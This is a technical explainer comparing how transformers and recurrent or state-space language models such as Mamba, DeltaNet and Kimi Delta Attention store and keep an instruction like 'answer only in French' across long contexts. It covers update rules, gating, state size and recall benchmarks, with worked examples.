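# How recurrent and state-space language models keep instructions, compared with transformers

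## What transformers and recurrent models keep of an instruction

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece and adding it to the text so far. People steer these models mainly with instructions in ordinary language, such as "keep it short", "never reveal a customer's address" or "write in French". They usually give an instruction once, at the start, and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. Instruction maintenance means that an instruction given once continues to shape the output as more text arrives.

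Whether it does so depends partly on what the model keeps of the text it has read, and two designs differ sharply in this. A transformer, the standard design since the late 2010s, keeps a separate entry for every piece of text and can look back at any of them. A recurrent model keeps one block of numbers of fixed size and updates it with each new piece. Mamba and the other state-space models are recurrent models, as are RWKV, DeltaNet and linear attention. Many recent models combine the two designs. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron among these hybrids.

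### Tokens, layers and the two kinds of store

A token is a piece of text, such as a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The context is all the text a model can use when it produces the next token, including its own output so far. The maximum length of the context is called the context window, and it is up to one million tokens for Anthropic's larger models, according to the company's *Context windows*. A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places at the start of the context, before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own apps use one to supply the current date and to encourage habits such as using a standard format for code.

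The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Part of a layer works on one token at a time. Another part brings in information from earlier tokens, and transformers and recurrent models do this differently.

In a transformer that part is full attention. For each token, the layer computes a key, a value and a query, each a list of numbers. The key acts as a label, the value as the content under that label, and the query as a search request. The layer compares the newest query q with the key k_i of every token i so far and turns the match scores into weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on token i is exp(q·k_i) divided by the sum of exp(q·k_j) over all tokens j so far. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache. Each new token adds an entry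 without changing the old ones.

A recurrent layer can compute the same queries, keys and values, but instead of keeping a growing cache, it blends each key and value into a fixed-size matrix called the state. The update rule varies between designs. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes the state as a compressed key-value cache, in which the layer stores each value under the direction of its key and retrieves it by multiplying the matrix by a query. The result mixes that value with any others stored under similar keys.

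*On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, an essay from Mamba co-author Albert Gu's research group, Goomba Lab, compares transformers to databases and state-space models to brains. A transformer stores every observation for later reference, while a state-space model continuously takes new input into a finite memory that holds a fuzzy record of a long past. The essay concedes that the analogy is a bit superficial, but it raises the possibility that the two designs also lose information differently, with state-space models forgetting in a more human way.

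### The running example

Suppose a system prompt contains the instruction "answer only in French" once, followed by 5,000 tokens of other text (roughly 3,750 English words) and then a question. Will the model still answer in French?

The distance fills only half a percent of a one-million-token window, so a transformer with such a window still has every token of the instruction in its cache. Compliance is also easy to check. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, used "Always reply in French" as one of their test prompts and scored the replies with a language-detection program. The transformers they tested became less compliant within eight rounds of conversation, contrary to the common assumption that a chatbot will obey its system prompt for as long as the conversation lasts. This gradual fall in compliance with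 an early instruction is called instruction drift.

If the intervening text includes the model's own replies in French, the model can pick up the language from them and hardly needs the instruction. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) distinguishes the readable text from the trace that the prompt leaves in the model's internal numbers, and argues that a property such as language plausibly persists through the text. The example is therefore clearest when the 5,000 tokens are someone else's English, such as a long document that the user has pasted in.

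### Four things that must go right

To answer in French, the model must store the instruction, keep the stored trace through the 5,000 tokens, and read it when the answer begins. The instruction must also outweigh everything else in the context that makes English more likely.

A transformer caches every token, whether or not it will matter later, while a recurrent model selects what to keep as each token arrives. Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, illustrate this with a driver who passes dozens of cars on the way to work and is then asked by a colleague how many were red. The driver almost certainly cannot say, but could have kept count if the question had come before the drive. A transformer is like a driver who has a video of the drive and can look back. An instruction at the top of the context is more like a question asked before the drive than like the cars. That should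 favour a recurrent model, at least in principle, because the instruction indicates what will matter later.

Full attention also keeps an instruction available as long as the text stays inside the context window. For longer conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, in which software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. An instruction in the replaced part then lasts only if the summary includes it. A recurrent model has no such cutoff, but it risks losing the instruction throughout the text, because all 5,000 tokens revise the same matrix that holds it. They can shrink or overwrite the old content. They can also crowd it, so that a query returns the instruction mixed with other material, which is called interference.

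A model can store and keep information perfectly and still fail to use it when it is needed. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dialogues in which a user mentions something early on, such as a cello in the trunk of the car, and much later says they have arrived. A good assistant would bring up the cello without being asked. The researchers also used the same dialogues to ask directly where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these direct questions correctly at lengths up to 100,000 tokens, while its rate of unprompted reminders fell from above 90% to below 40%. The model could retrieve the information but did not act on it, which resembles what psychologists call goal neglect, a person's failure to act on a rule that they have understood and can still state.

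The cello is a fact rather than an instruction like "answer only in French", and that difference is large. When the user explicitly asked for a warning, GPT-4.1's success on this type of dialogue at 40,000 tokens rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. Stronger models also do better without the explicit request. Across all types of dialogue, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort still gave about 93% of the reminders at that length.

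When an instruction applies also affects how well models follow it. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule and then added a second task, such as an arithmetic problem. Compliance with some rules that apply at the end of a reply, like closing on a set phrase, fell by up to 50 percentage points. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words fell much less. The exact figures are rough because there were only six prompts per type of rule. Mittal's explanation is still plausible, which is that a ban applies at every token, while a closing phrase is needed only once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction. A French-only rule is more like a ban, since it applies to every word of the answer.

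English is a strong competitor to the requested language, and not only because the example contains 3,750 words of it. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found that when models slipped out of the requested language, they mostly slipped into English, even if the documents were in neither language. Instructions can also conflict with each other. In one test from *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the system prompt demanded French only and the user demanded English only. The model apologised in English that it could respond only in French, then wrote the requested blog post in French. When the demands were swapped, it explained in French that it could not write a post only in French.

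Even an ordinary added request can make a model less likely to follow an instruction. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated request to the user's last message, GPT-4o's unprompted reminders fell from 63% to 22% on the short version of the dialogues, and those of GPT-5.2 at high effort fell from 98% to 92%. Mittal found that a prominent heading over the rule plus a closing reminder restored compliance to 90–100%, so the models could still follow the rule despite the added work.

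Neither of these two studies compared transformers with recurrent models. Most of the evidence comparing them comes from copying and recall tests, which cover only part of what following an instruction requires. In an associative recall test, the model sees an item paired with a cue and must later produce the item when the cue returns. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) gives the example of a text in which Maya leaves her notebook in the kitchen, followed by a question about where she left it. In a copying test, the model reads a passage and then a marker, and must reproduce the passage. Both tests measure storage and survival, but they contain no rival instruction, and they measure reading only in its easiest form because the test supplies the cue and determines when the model must respond.

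In one of Lindqvist and Orvieto's controls, models retrieved an answer from a document far more often when the prompt contained an exact cue. They replaced the answer to a trivia question in the document with a different one and checked whether models gave the replacement. A full-attention model did so on 16.4% of examples with the ordinary question, and on 73.8% when the prompt repeated the four words that came just before the answer in the document. For a recurrent model, Kimi Delta Attention, the figures were 14.4% and 60.3%, so the exact cue widened the gap between the two models from 2 to 13.5 percentage points. In their copying test, they also froze the recurrent state while the model wrote out its copy, so the model's own output couldn't change the state.

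A recall score is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a model will follow an instruction, and it can be wrong in either direction. A model may be able to recite "answer only in French" and still answer in English. It may also lose the exact words but keep a tendency to answer in French, which is all the task requires.

### How large the two stores are

The difference in storage is easy to calculate for a single layer. Layers usually split their work among several heads, parallel units that each have their own keys, values and queries. In this example, the layer has 16 heads of width 128, so each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers.

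A recurrent head of this shape stores values under keys in a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. With sixteen heads, the whole state is 262,144 numbers, however long the text. A full-attention layer of the same shape stores one key and one value per head for each token, or 2 × 16 × 128 = 4,096 numbers per token. The state is therefore as large as the cache for 64 tokens (262,144 / 4,096), about 48 English words. By the end of the running example's 5,000 tokens, the cache holds about 20.5 million numbers, 78 times as many as the state.

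Many transformers save memory by letting several heads share the same keys and values. If the 16 query heads share 2 key-value heads, each token adds only 2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers to the cache, and the state is the same size as the cache for 512 tokens. At 5,000 tokens, the cache is about ten times the size of the state. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out that sharing makes each entry smaller, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. By its figures, the cache for Llama-3-70B, which already shares keys and values, takes up about 1.6 gigabytes for 5,000 tokens and 42 gigabytes for 128,000. This memory use is a large part of the appeal of a fixed-size state.

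Break-even points for published models are of the same order. *Interdomain Attention* (2026) reports the sizes for layers with 32 heads of width 64, and Shin reports them for all of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 recurrent layers and 8 full-attention layers.

| Case | Numbers added to the cache per token | Numbers in the state | Text length at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked layer, 16 key-value heads | 4,096 | 262,144 | 64 tokens |
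| Worked layer, 2 shared key-value heads | 512 | 262,144 | 512 tokens |
| One layer at 1.3 billion parameters, *Interdomain Attention* | 4,096 | 524,288 | 128 tokens |
| All layers of Qwen3.5-4B, Shin | 16,384 | about 12.6 million | 768 tokens |

The Qwen figure is high partly because the model has three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. Comparing one recurrent layer with one full-attention layer would put the break-even point at 256 tokens.

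Below the break-even length, the recurrent model has the larger store, as *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) also notes. The count of numbers is only a rough guide to how much text a store can hold, because the numbers in a cache and in different kinds of state are evidently not interchangeable. When Shin rounded the cache of the Qwen3.5 models to 4 bits per number, prediction error rose by at most 0.03 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Rounding the state in the same way raised the error by about one nat in those models, but not at all in Falcon-H1, a hybrid built on Mamba-2.

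### Two naive predictions

*Mamba Explained*, a popular introduction published in The Gradient, says that transformers look back at their context "with theoretically perfect recall", while in traditional recurrent networks "discarded information cannot be recovered". If the same holds for instructions, a transformer should be able to recall any instruction in its context, and a traditional recurrent network should be unable to recover one it has discarded.

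The cello dialogues suggest that a transformer may stop following an instruction that is still in its cache. Storing an instruction is only part of following it, so the 5,000 tokens after "answer only in French" could make a difference even though the instruction is intact.

A recurrent model's limited state doesn't necessarily make it forget an instruction as the text goes on. A state the size of a 64-token cache, or even a 512-token one, cannot hold 5,000 tokens in full, so the model must lose some information. But the instruction is only a handful of those tokens, so the model could still keep it.

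## How a fixed-size state writes, keeps and overwrites text

In a recurrent model, each layer revises its state at every token using a formula called the update rule. This rule largely determines whether an instruction such as "answer only in French" survives 5,000 tokens of English. Current designs all write new content to the state in much the same way, but they differ in what they do to the content already there.

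### Adding without removing

Plain linear attention has the simplest rule. In the notation of Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, S_t is one head's state after token t, and k_t, v_t and q_t are that token's key, value and query:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The product k_t v_tᵀ is a matrix with a row for each number in the key and a column for each number in the value. Each cell holds the product of its row's number and its column's number. Reading the state with a query returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the match between its key and the query.

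A two-dimensional example shows what this does to an instruction. Let the first number in a value stand for a push towards French and the second for the content of some later item. The instruction has key (1, 0) and value (1, 0). The later item has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap. After both writes, the state has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and reading it with the instruction's key returns (1, 0.6). The instruction is still at full strength, but 0.6 of the other item comes with it, which is called interference. After a hundred such items, the same read would return (1, 60), even though the instruction's own component is still 1.

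Full attention handles the same overlap better because it passes the match scores through an exponential. If the query is ten times as long, the scores are 10 and 6, and the instruction gets 98% of the weight. In linear attention, the longer query returns (10, 6), the same mixture as before. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that attention without the exponential and the normalisation gives exactly the same outputs as the additive matrix. Without those two operations, a transformer's growing cache would therefore be no more powerful than a fixed-size state.

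A linear layer can also use a different query. The query (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the later item's key, so it returns (1, 0) without interference from that item. But this requires spare directions, and two-dimensional keys allow only two perpendicular directions, while a head of width 128 allows 128. With more keys than that, collisions are inevitable, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks*. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's recall tests, however, accuracy declined smoothly as pairs were added.

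### Shrinking the whole state

Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a forget gate α_t, a number between 0 and 1, before each write:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The fraction of an instruction that remains is then the product of all the gate values since it was written. If the gate is constant, small differences in its value greatly change that fraction.

| Constant gate | Tokens until the trace halves | Trace left after 5,000 tokens |
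|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | practically none |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 61% |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 95% |

In practice the gate varies, because the layer computes it from each token. Gated DeltaNet uses Mamba-2's formula. The layer computes a score z from the token, turns the score into a positive step size Δ = ln(1 + e^z), and sets the gate to e^(−aΔ), where a is a learned rate. The term "step size" comes from the continuous-time equations behind state-space models, in which a larger step means more time passes and more of the old state decays. With a = 1, a score of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, a score of −6.9 gives 0.999, and a score of −9.2 gives 0.9999.

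A model can therefore learn to hold a trace almost unchanged through a long document by producing very negative scores for the document's tokens. It has to do this consistently, because in a 5,000-token document, ten tokens with a gate of 0.5 would cut the trace to about a thousandth of its size even if the other 4,990 left it unchanged.

In the original Mamba, the step size also affects how strongly each token is written into the state. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version in which, for one suitable setting, each number x in the state follows x_t = (1 − Δ_t) x_{t−1} + Δ_t u_t, where u_t is the input and the step size Δ_t lies between 0 and 1. A small step keeps most of the old content and adds little of the new token, while a large step replaces most of the old content. A token with a small step therefore barely changes an instruction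 held in such a number, but any token with a large step weakens it.

Mamba-2's gate has a different drawback. It shrinks everything in a head by the same factor, so, as Yang and colleagues note, the head can't forget one association without forgetting the rest. Clearing old material is useful when the topic changes, for example when a pasted document begins, but a standing instruction should survive that change. One solution is to let some heads clear old material while others keep it, since each head has its own gate. Another is to make some layers retain information longer than others, as in the hierarchically gated recurrent network described in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025). Its forget gate has a learned minimum that rises with depth, so upper layers have to keep information for longer.

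### Replacing what a key already holds

DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which reads the state before writing to it. The layer looks up what the new key currently returns, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

The writing strength β_t lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the token. For keys of length 1, β_t = 1 replaces the old value completely and β_t = 0 leaves the state unchanged.

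In the two-dimensional example, the state holds only the instruction when the later item arrives. Reading with the item's key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.6, 0), which differs from the item's value by (−0.6, 1). The delta rule writes this difference at full strength, giving a state with the rows (0.64, 0.6) and (−0.48, 0.8). The item's key now returns exactly its value, (0, 1). The instruction's key returns (0.64, 0.6), so the instruction has lost 36% of its strength and is still mixed with the item. In general, if the match between the two keys is m, writing the later item at strength β leaves 1 − βm² of a freshly stored instruction.

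The delta rule helps when keys recur. If the same item arrives a hundred times, the difference is zero after the first write, so reading the instruction still returns (0.64, 0.6), compared with (1, 60) under plain addition. The delta rule also handles a change of instruction. If "answer only in English" arrives under the same key as the French rule, the delta rule returns only the new instruction, whereas plain addition returns both together.

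Text with many different keys weakens the instruction more. A third item with key (0.6, −0.8) and no French content would reduce the instruction's strength from 0.64 to 0.18. The loss per token is smaller at realistic sizes, but it accumulates. If the document's keys pointed in random directions in a head of width 128, and the layer wrote every token at full strength, the instruction would lose on average 1/128 of its remaining strength per token and halve about every 88 tokens. DeltaNet can therefore lose an instruction quickly through ordinary writing, even though it has no forget gate. To avoid this, a trained model must write most tokens weakly or give them keys nearly orthogonal to the instruction's key.

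In retrieval tests by Yang and colleagues, DeltaNet kept a planted fact much better than Mamba-2 when the filler text was repetitive, but worse when the filler was real essays.

### Combining decay and replacement

Gated DeltaNet shrinks the state, then applies the delta rule to what is left. If the gate is 0.9 when the overlapping item arrives, the instruction falls to 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576. The two losses always multiply. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that over many tokens the gates factor out of the delta-rule steps completely, because each gate is a single number per head. Holding an instruction for 5,000 tokens therefore requires both gates whose product stays close to 1 and writes that overlap little with the instruction's key.

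Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*, replaces the single gate with a separate one for each number, or channel, of the key. In the example, the instruction's key (1, 0) lies entirely in the first channel. With a gate of 0.99999 in that channel and 0.9 in the second, decay would leave 95% of the instruction after 5,000 tokens, while content in the second channel would halve in about seven tokens. The head could therefore clear the old topic and keep the instruction. The formula doesn't show whether a trained model places instructions in channels that decay slowly.

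Even with separate gates, a delta-rule layer can actively remove only content stored under the key it is writing to. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) identifies this as a limitation, since the layer must erase old content and write new content at the same key. A sentence such as "forget the language rule" could delete the rule directly only if its key resembled the rule's key. RWKV-7 relaxes this constraint by reading the old state with one vector, a_t, and subtracting the result under another, b_t. In the general form of the rule, neither vector has to equal the incoming key.

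Gated DeltaNet-2 (Hatamizadeh et al.) uses separate gates to control how much old content is removed and how much new content is written, whereas the earlier delta-rule models set both amounts with β_t. A token can therefore add its value while removing little of what was there. The direction of removal still comes from the current key.

The table writes all the rules in the same notation, with D_t for a diagonal matrix of channel gates.

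| Design | New state S_t | Effect on an instruction in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | Keeps its strength, but later values mix in |
| Mamba-2 | α_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | Shrinks with everything else in the head |
| DeltaNet | S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀk_t)ᵀ | Loses strength when a new key overlaps its key |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1}ᵀk_t)ᵀ | Shrinks uniformly and loses strength to overlapping keys |
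| Kimi Delta Attention | D_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − (D_t S_{t−1})ᵀk_t)ᵀ | Shrinks at a rate set by its channels, and loses strength to overlapping keys |
| RWKV-7 | (D_t − b_t a_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ | Shrinks by channel, and can lose strength to a token with a different key |

### Why selective storage needs two layers

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997, computes its gates from both the current input and the network's previous state. An instruction already in memory could therefore affect what the layer keeps next.

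The newer models compute their gates from the layer's input alone to make training faster. When gates also depend on the previous state, a computer has to finish one token before it can start the next. Without that dependence, it can compute the gates for a whole text at once. Each update is then a known linear operation, and the computer can combine these operations in parallel. The delta rule fits this scheme even though it reads the state, because the token alone determines the key and the writing strength.

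The drawback of an input-dependent gate is that a layer treats the same input in the same way whatever came before it. Zattra and colleagues prove that this matters even in a very small task, where the model must store whichever token follows a trigger token and return it when the trigger reappears. A state consisting of a single number can solve the task for any vocabulary size and text length if the gate depends on the state. The trigger pushes the state to a large value, which opens the gate for the next token, and storing that token almost closes the gate again. With an input-dependent gate, a single number fails even with three possible tokens and texts five tokens long, because the gate opens equally far for a token whether or not the trigger came just before it.

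The proof covers a single layer on its own, with the smallest possible state. Real Mamba layers usually mix in the last few tokens before computing their gates, which would help with a trigger one token back but not with an instruction 5,000 tokens back. In larger trained models, state-dependent gates still did better than input-dependent gates on the trigger task. Input-dependent gates did better on a task where whether to store a token can be judged from the token itself, and combining the two worked best overall.

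Stacking layers avoids the restriction. Park and Yang point out that linear recurrent models need at least two layers for earlier text to guide what they store. The lower layer keeps the instruction in its state. At each later token, it reads that state and adds the result to the token's vector, which it passes to the upper layer. The upper layer's gates can then respond to both the token and the instruction. Park and Yang found this division in a small four-layer RWKV-7 that they had trained to remember whichever record an opening cue named. Copying only the first layer's state from a run with the cue into a run without it restored recall of the record, but copying the other layers' states did not.

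A single layer could hold the French rule without this mechanism if the document's tokens produced weak gating and harmless keys whatever the instruction said. An instruction such as "list every customer who complained" does need the mechanism, because the instruction determines which parts of the document the model has to store. The model also needs it to tell a real instruction from a quotation of the same words deep inside a document, since a first layer that receives only the local text would process both identically.

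A model with several layers doesn't necessarily learn to use them this way. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) compared the gate values that Mamba gave to an entry it would need later with those it gave to distracting entries. The gates separated the two much better when a flag beside the needed entry marked it as relevant. Copying the gate values for that entry from the flagged run into the unflagged run restored the full flagged accuracy, and the reverse swap removed the advantage. Without the flag, the state evidently had room for the entry, but the gates failed to select it. The formatting markers that usually come with system prompts might serve as such flags, but the experiment tested retrieval, not instructions.

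### How the gate affects what a model learns

The forget gate also affects training. A model can learn to use something from early in a text only if a trace of it remains when the model makes its prediction. In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) found that strong gating (fast decay) can make a model more likely to memorise answers in its weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, when it should read them from the context.

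Their theoretical task uses a fixed set of P items, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. Each training text lists some of the items with their labels, each flipped with probability ε, and the model must then give the label that one of those items had in that text. A model that memorises the usual labels is right with probability 1 − ε, but to always be right it must use the labels in the text.

In an analysis of a simplified Mamba layer with one gate value for all tokens, the solution the layer learns first depends on how much of a label's trace survives until the question. The threshold is roughly √((1 − 2ε)/P), where P is the number of items and ε is the chance of flipping. With 100 items and a 10% chance of flipping, the threshold is about 0.09, so the layer learns to memorise first if less than 9% of the trace survives. At a constant gate of 0.999, this happens once the label is more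 than about 2,400 tokens back.

The model eventually switches from memorising to reading the context, but this can take extremely long. If a small fraction α of the trace survives at the start of training, the time before the switch grows as 1/(α ln(1/α)). Because α falls exponentially with distance, moving the label from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens back at a gate of 0.999 would make the switch take roughly seventy times as long. The problem can arise even when the state has ample room for the answer.

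Their experiments with trained models fit this account. In one, a model read up to 512 pairs of keys and values, each eight tokens long, and had to answer questions about the earliest pairs. Memorising could get about 43% of the values right. Models that started training with strong gating stayed at that level, while those that started with weaker gating reached perfect accuracy.

Removing the gate does not solve the problem in general, because irrelevant material accumulates without decay. In the simplified model with items of width 128, the formula for the error rate without decay gives about 13% with 100 distractors and 44% with 5,000, where guessing would give 50%. Decay limits this noise but also restricts reading to recent text, so an instruction 5,000 tokens back would be nearly lost with or without it. However, the simplified layer cannot vary its gate from token to token, and this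 variation is the main way a real model could keep the document from drowning out the instruction.

Other results suggest that the value of gating depends on the task. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* that gating and rapid forgetting helped recall on their synthetic tests. But in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, which required models to retain many pairs at once, the gated designs learned more slowly than plain linear attention and DeltaNet.

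Tong and colleagues came closest to testing instruction-following in an experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba models. They rescaled the decay rate after the main training, then fine-tuned the models to call software tools from a list in the prompt. The most relevant tool usually came first, farthest from the point where the model had to use it. Models with weaker gating were moderately more accurate and called tools that were not on the list less often. Calling an unlisted tool resembles acting on habits from training instead of following the prompt. Tong and colleagues did not test whether the same happens with instructions, but it plausibly could. A strongly gated model would then do well on system prompts that ask for its usual behaviour but badly on those that ask for something unusual.

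## Limits on copying and recall from a fixed-size state

A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, however good its update rule. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that this limit applies to copying random strings of tokens exactly.

Once a recurrent model has read the string, its output depends only on its state. A state of b bits has at most 2^b settings, so the model can produce at most 2^b different outputs. With D possible tokens there are D^L strings of length L, so the model copies at most a fraction 2^b/D^L of them correctly. Each missing bit halves that fraction, so a state that is ten bits too small fails on at least 99.9% of strings. This limit applies to any update rule and any number of parameters, because the parameters don't change with the string.

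Exact copying thus requires L × log₂ D bits, which grows with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token takes about 15 bits, so 5,000 random tokens take about 75,000. English takes fewer because it is partly predictable. A single recurrent head of 128 × 128 16-bit numbers holds about 262,000 bits, so by this count it could store the document in the running example three times over.

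This is consistent with the earlier finding that a whole layer's state can be only as large as the cache for 64 tokens, because a cache entry takes up far more than the 15 bits needed to identify its token.

A transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original string, and writes the token that follows them there. This fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the chance of that is below L²/D^n. For L = 5,000 and D = 32,000, runs of three tokens bring it below one in a million. Much longer strings need only slightly longer runs, so a small network can copy very long strings. Its cache still grows in proportion to the string, and by the same counting argument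 no exact copier could use much less memory.

### Early comparisons of trained models

The theorem does not show what models learn in practice. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. When trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, both designs learned to copy them, but Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A transformer with a position encoding designed for the task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. It appeared to have learned the lookup method, because repeating a sequence of five or more letters within a string lowered its accuracy, while repeating a shorter one made no difference.

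They also compared pretrained language models, which were trained on general text and not on copying. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, copied ordinary passages far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, even though the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold the passages. Both designs copied less accurately when the words were shuffled, which makes a passage harder to compress, and the largest Mamba then failed on every 300-token passage.

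Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar limit for associative recall in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, showing that the state must grow in proportion to the text. To see why, suppose each of N keys is paired with either 0 or 1, which gives 2^N possible lists. If two different lists leave the model in the same state, it gives the same answers for both and so is wrong about at least one. Answering every question correctly for every list therefore requires a different state for each list, which takes at least N bits.

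In these experiments, a larger state almost always improved recall within a given design. Designs with states of the same size still differed in recall, and Mamba made the best use of a small state among the earlier designs tested. General benchmarks showed little of the recall gap between Mamba and transformers. At 1.3 billion parameters, a transformer scored 47.6% and a Mamba model 46.8% on common-sense questions with short prompts. On one test of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 73.2% and the Mamba model 12.9%.

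*Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, using one-layer models with equal parameter counts. Each model read between 8 and 512 pairs, then 64 distractors, then the questions. Full attention answered every question correctly at all sizes. Linear attention's accuracy fell to 34% at 512 pairs, and a state-space model with the same state size did no better than chance beyond 32 pairs. Storage capacity cannot explain the difference between these last two models, because their states were the same size. Some of the difference may come from how well each one trained, since recall in recurrent models is very sensitive to the learning rate (Zhang, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*).

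### The phone-book test

Jelassi and colleagues also gave pretrained models an invented phone book, with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer they tested beat the largest Mamba.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, using 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The transformer was nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens. Training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens did not fix this, although it cut its gap with the transformer on a multiple-choice exam from 17 percentage points to about one.

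The counting argument cannot explain a failure at 500 tokens, because Mamba-2's state is large enough to hold that many. With the 256,000-token vocabulary of these models, 500 tokens take about 9,000 bits to store. Each of Mamba-2's 56 layers has a state of about a million numbers, according to the published dimensions.

The wrong answers usually shared several digits with the correct number, in the same positions, which Waleffe and colleagues describe as fuzzy memory. The state had evidently kept some information about each entry, but too little to reproduce it exactly.

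Both groups also tried giving the question first, which is the closest these tests come to an instruction at the top of a prompt. In Jelassi and colleagues' version, the model was given a short run of tokens, then a long string, and had to output what followed that run in the string. A recurrent model can hold the run in its state and ignore everything that doesn't match. The recurrent models, trained on strings of up to 30 tokens, handled much longer ones perfectly, matching the best transformer and outperforming the others. When the run came after the string, they did poorly beyond the lengths they had trained on.

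Waleffe and colleagues named the person before showing the phone book. This helped their Mamba models, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. Training most likely explains the difference from Jelassi and colleagues' results. Jelassi and colleagues trained their models on exactly this task, while Waleffe and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models had only been trained to predict general text. Giving the query first helps a recurrent model only if it has learned to use the query to select what to keep in its state.

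### How much one layer can learn to store

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how many key-value pairs a state holds when a model is trained specifically for recall. The number of pairs grew in proportion to the size of the state. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, divided equally between keys and values, the state held roughly one pair for every 32 numbers, so a state of 1,024 numbers held about 32 pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,768, it held roughly one pair for every 36 numbers. Raising the parameter count sixteenfold without changing the size of the state made little difference.

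This practical capacity is far below the theoretical one. A value chosen from 4,096 possibilities carries 12 bits, so the models stored 12 bits of answers in 32 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 2% of the limit given by the counting argument.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports similar scaling. In a simplified multi-layer Mamba, recall depended on a single effective state size, so more layers could compensate for smaller states. If this holds in full models, a deep model could store considerably more than one layer can.

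Lindqvist and Orvieto used their ratio to predict how many pairs one layer of a real language model could hold. Each layer of their 340-million-parameter models has a state of 131,072 numbers, which should hold about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of this size on progressively longer lists. Given 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

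Copying random tokens gave nearly the same ratio, about one token for every 30 numbers. But at full size, the designs differed widely even though their states were equally large.

| Single layer, state of 131,072 numbers | Tokens copied correctly out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 |
| Linear attention, one forget gate per head | 3,428 |
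| Linear attention, one forget gate per channel | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 |

The forget gates explain much of this. Gated DeltaNet learned gates so close to 1 that fixing them at exactly 1 left its accuracy unchanged. In Kimi Delta Attention, 44% of the channels lost half their content in less than one token, so they contributed almost nothing to copying a long string. Separate gates for each channel could in principle protect an instruction, but here they mainly gave the model more ways to discard information.

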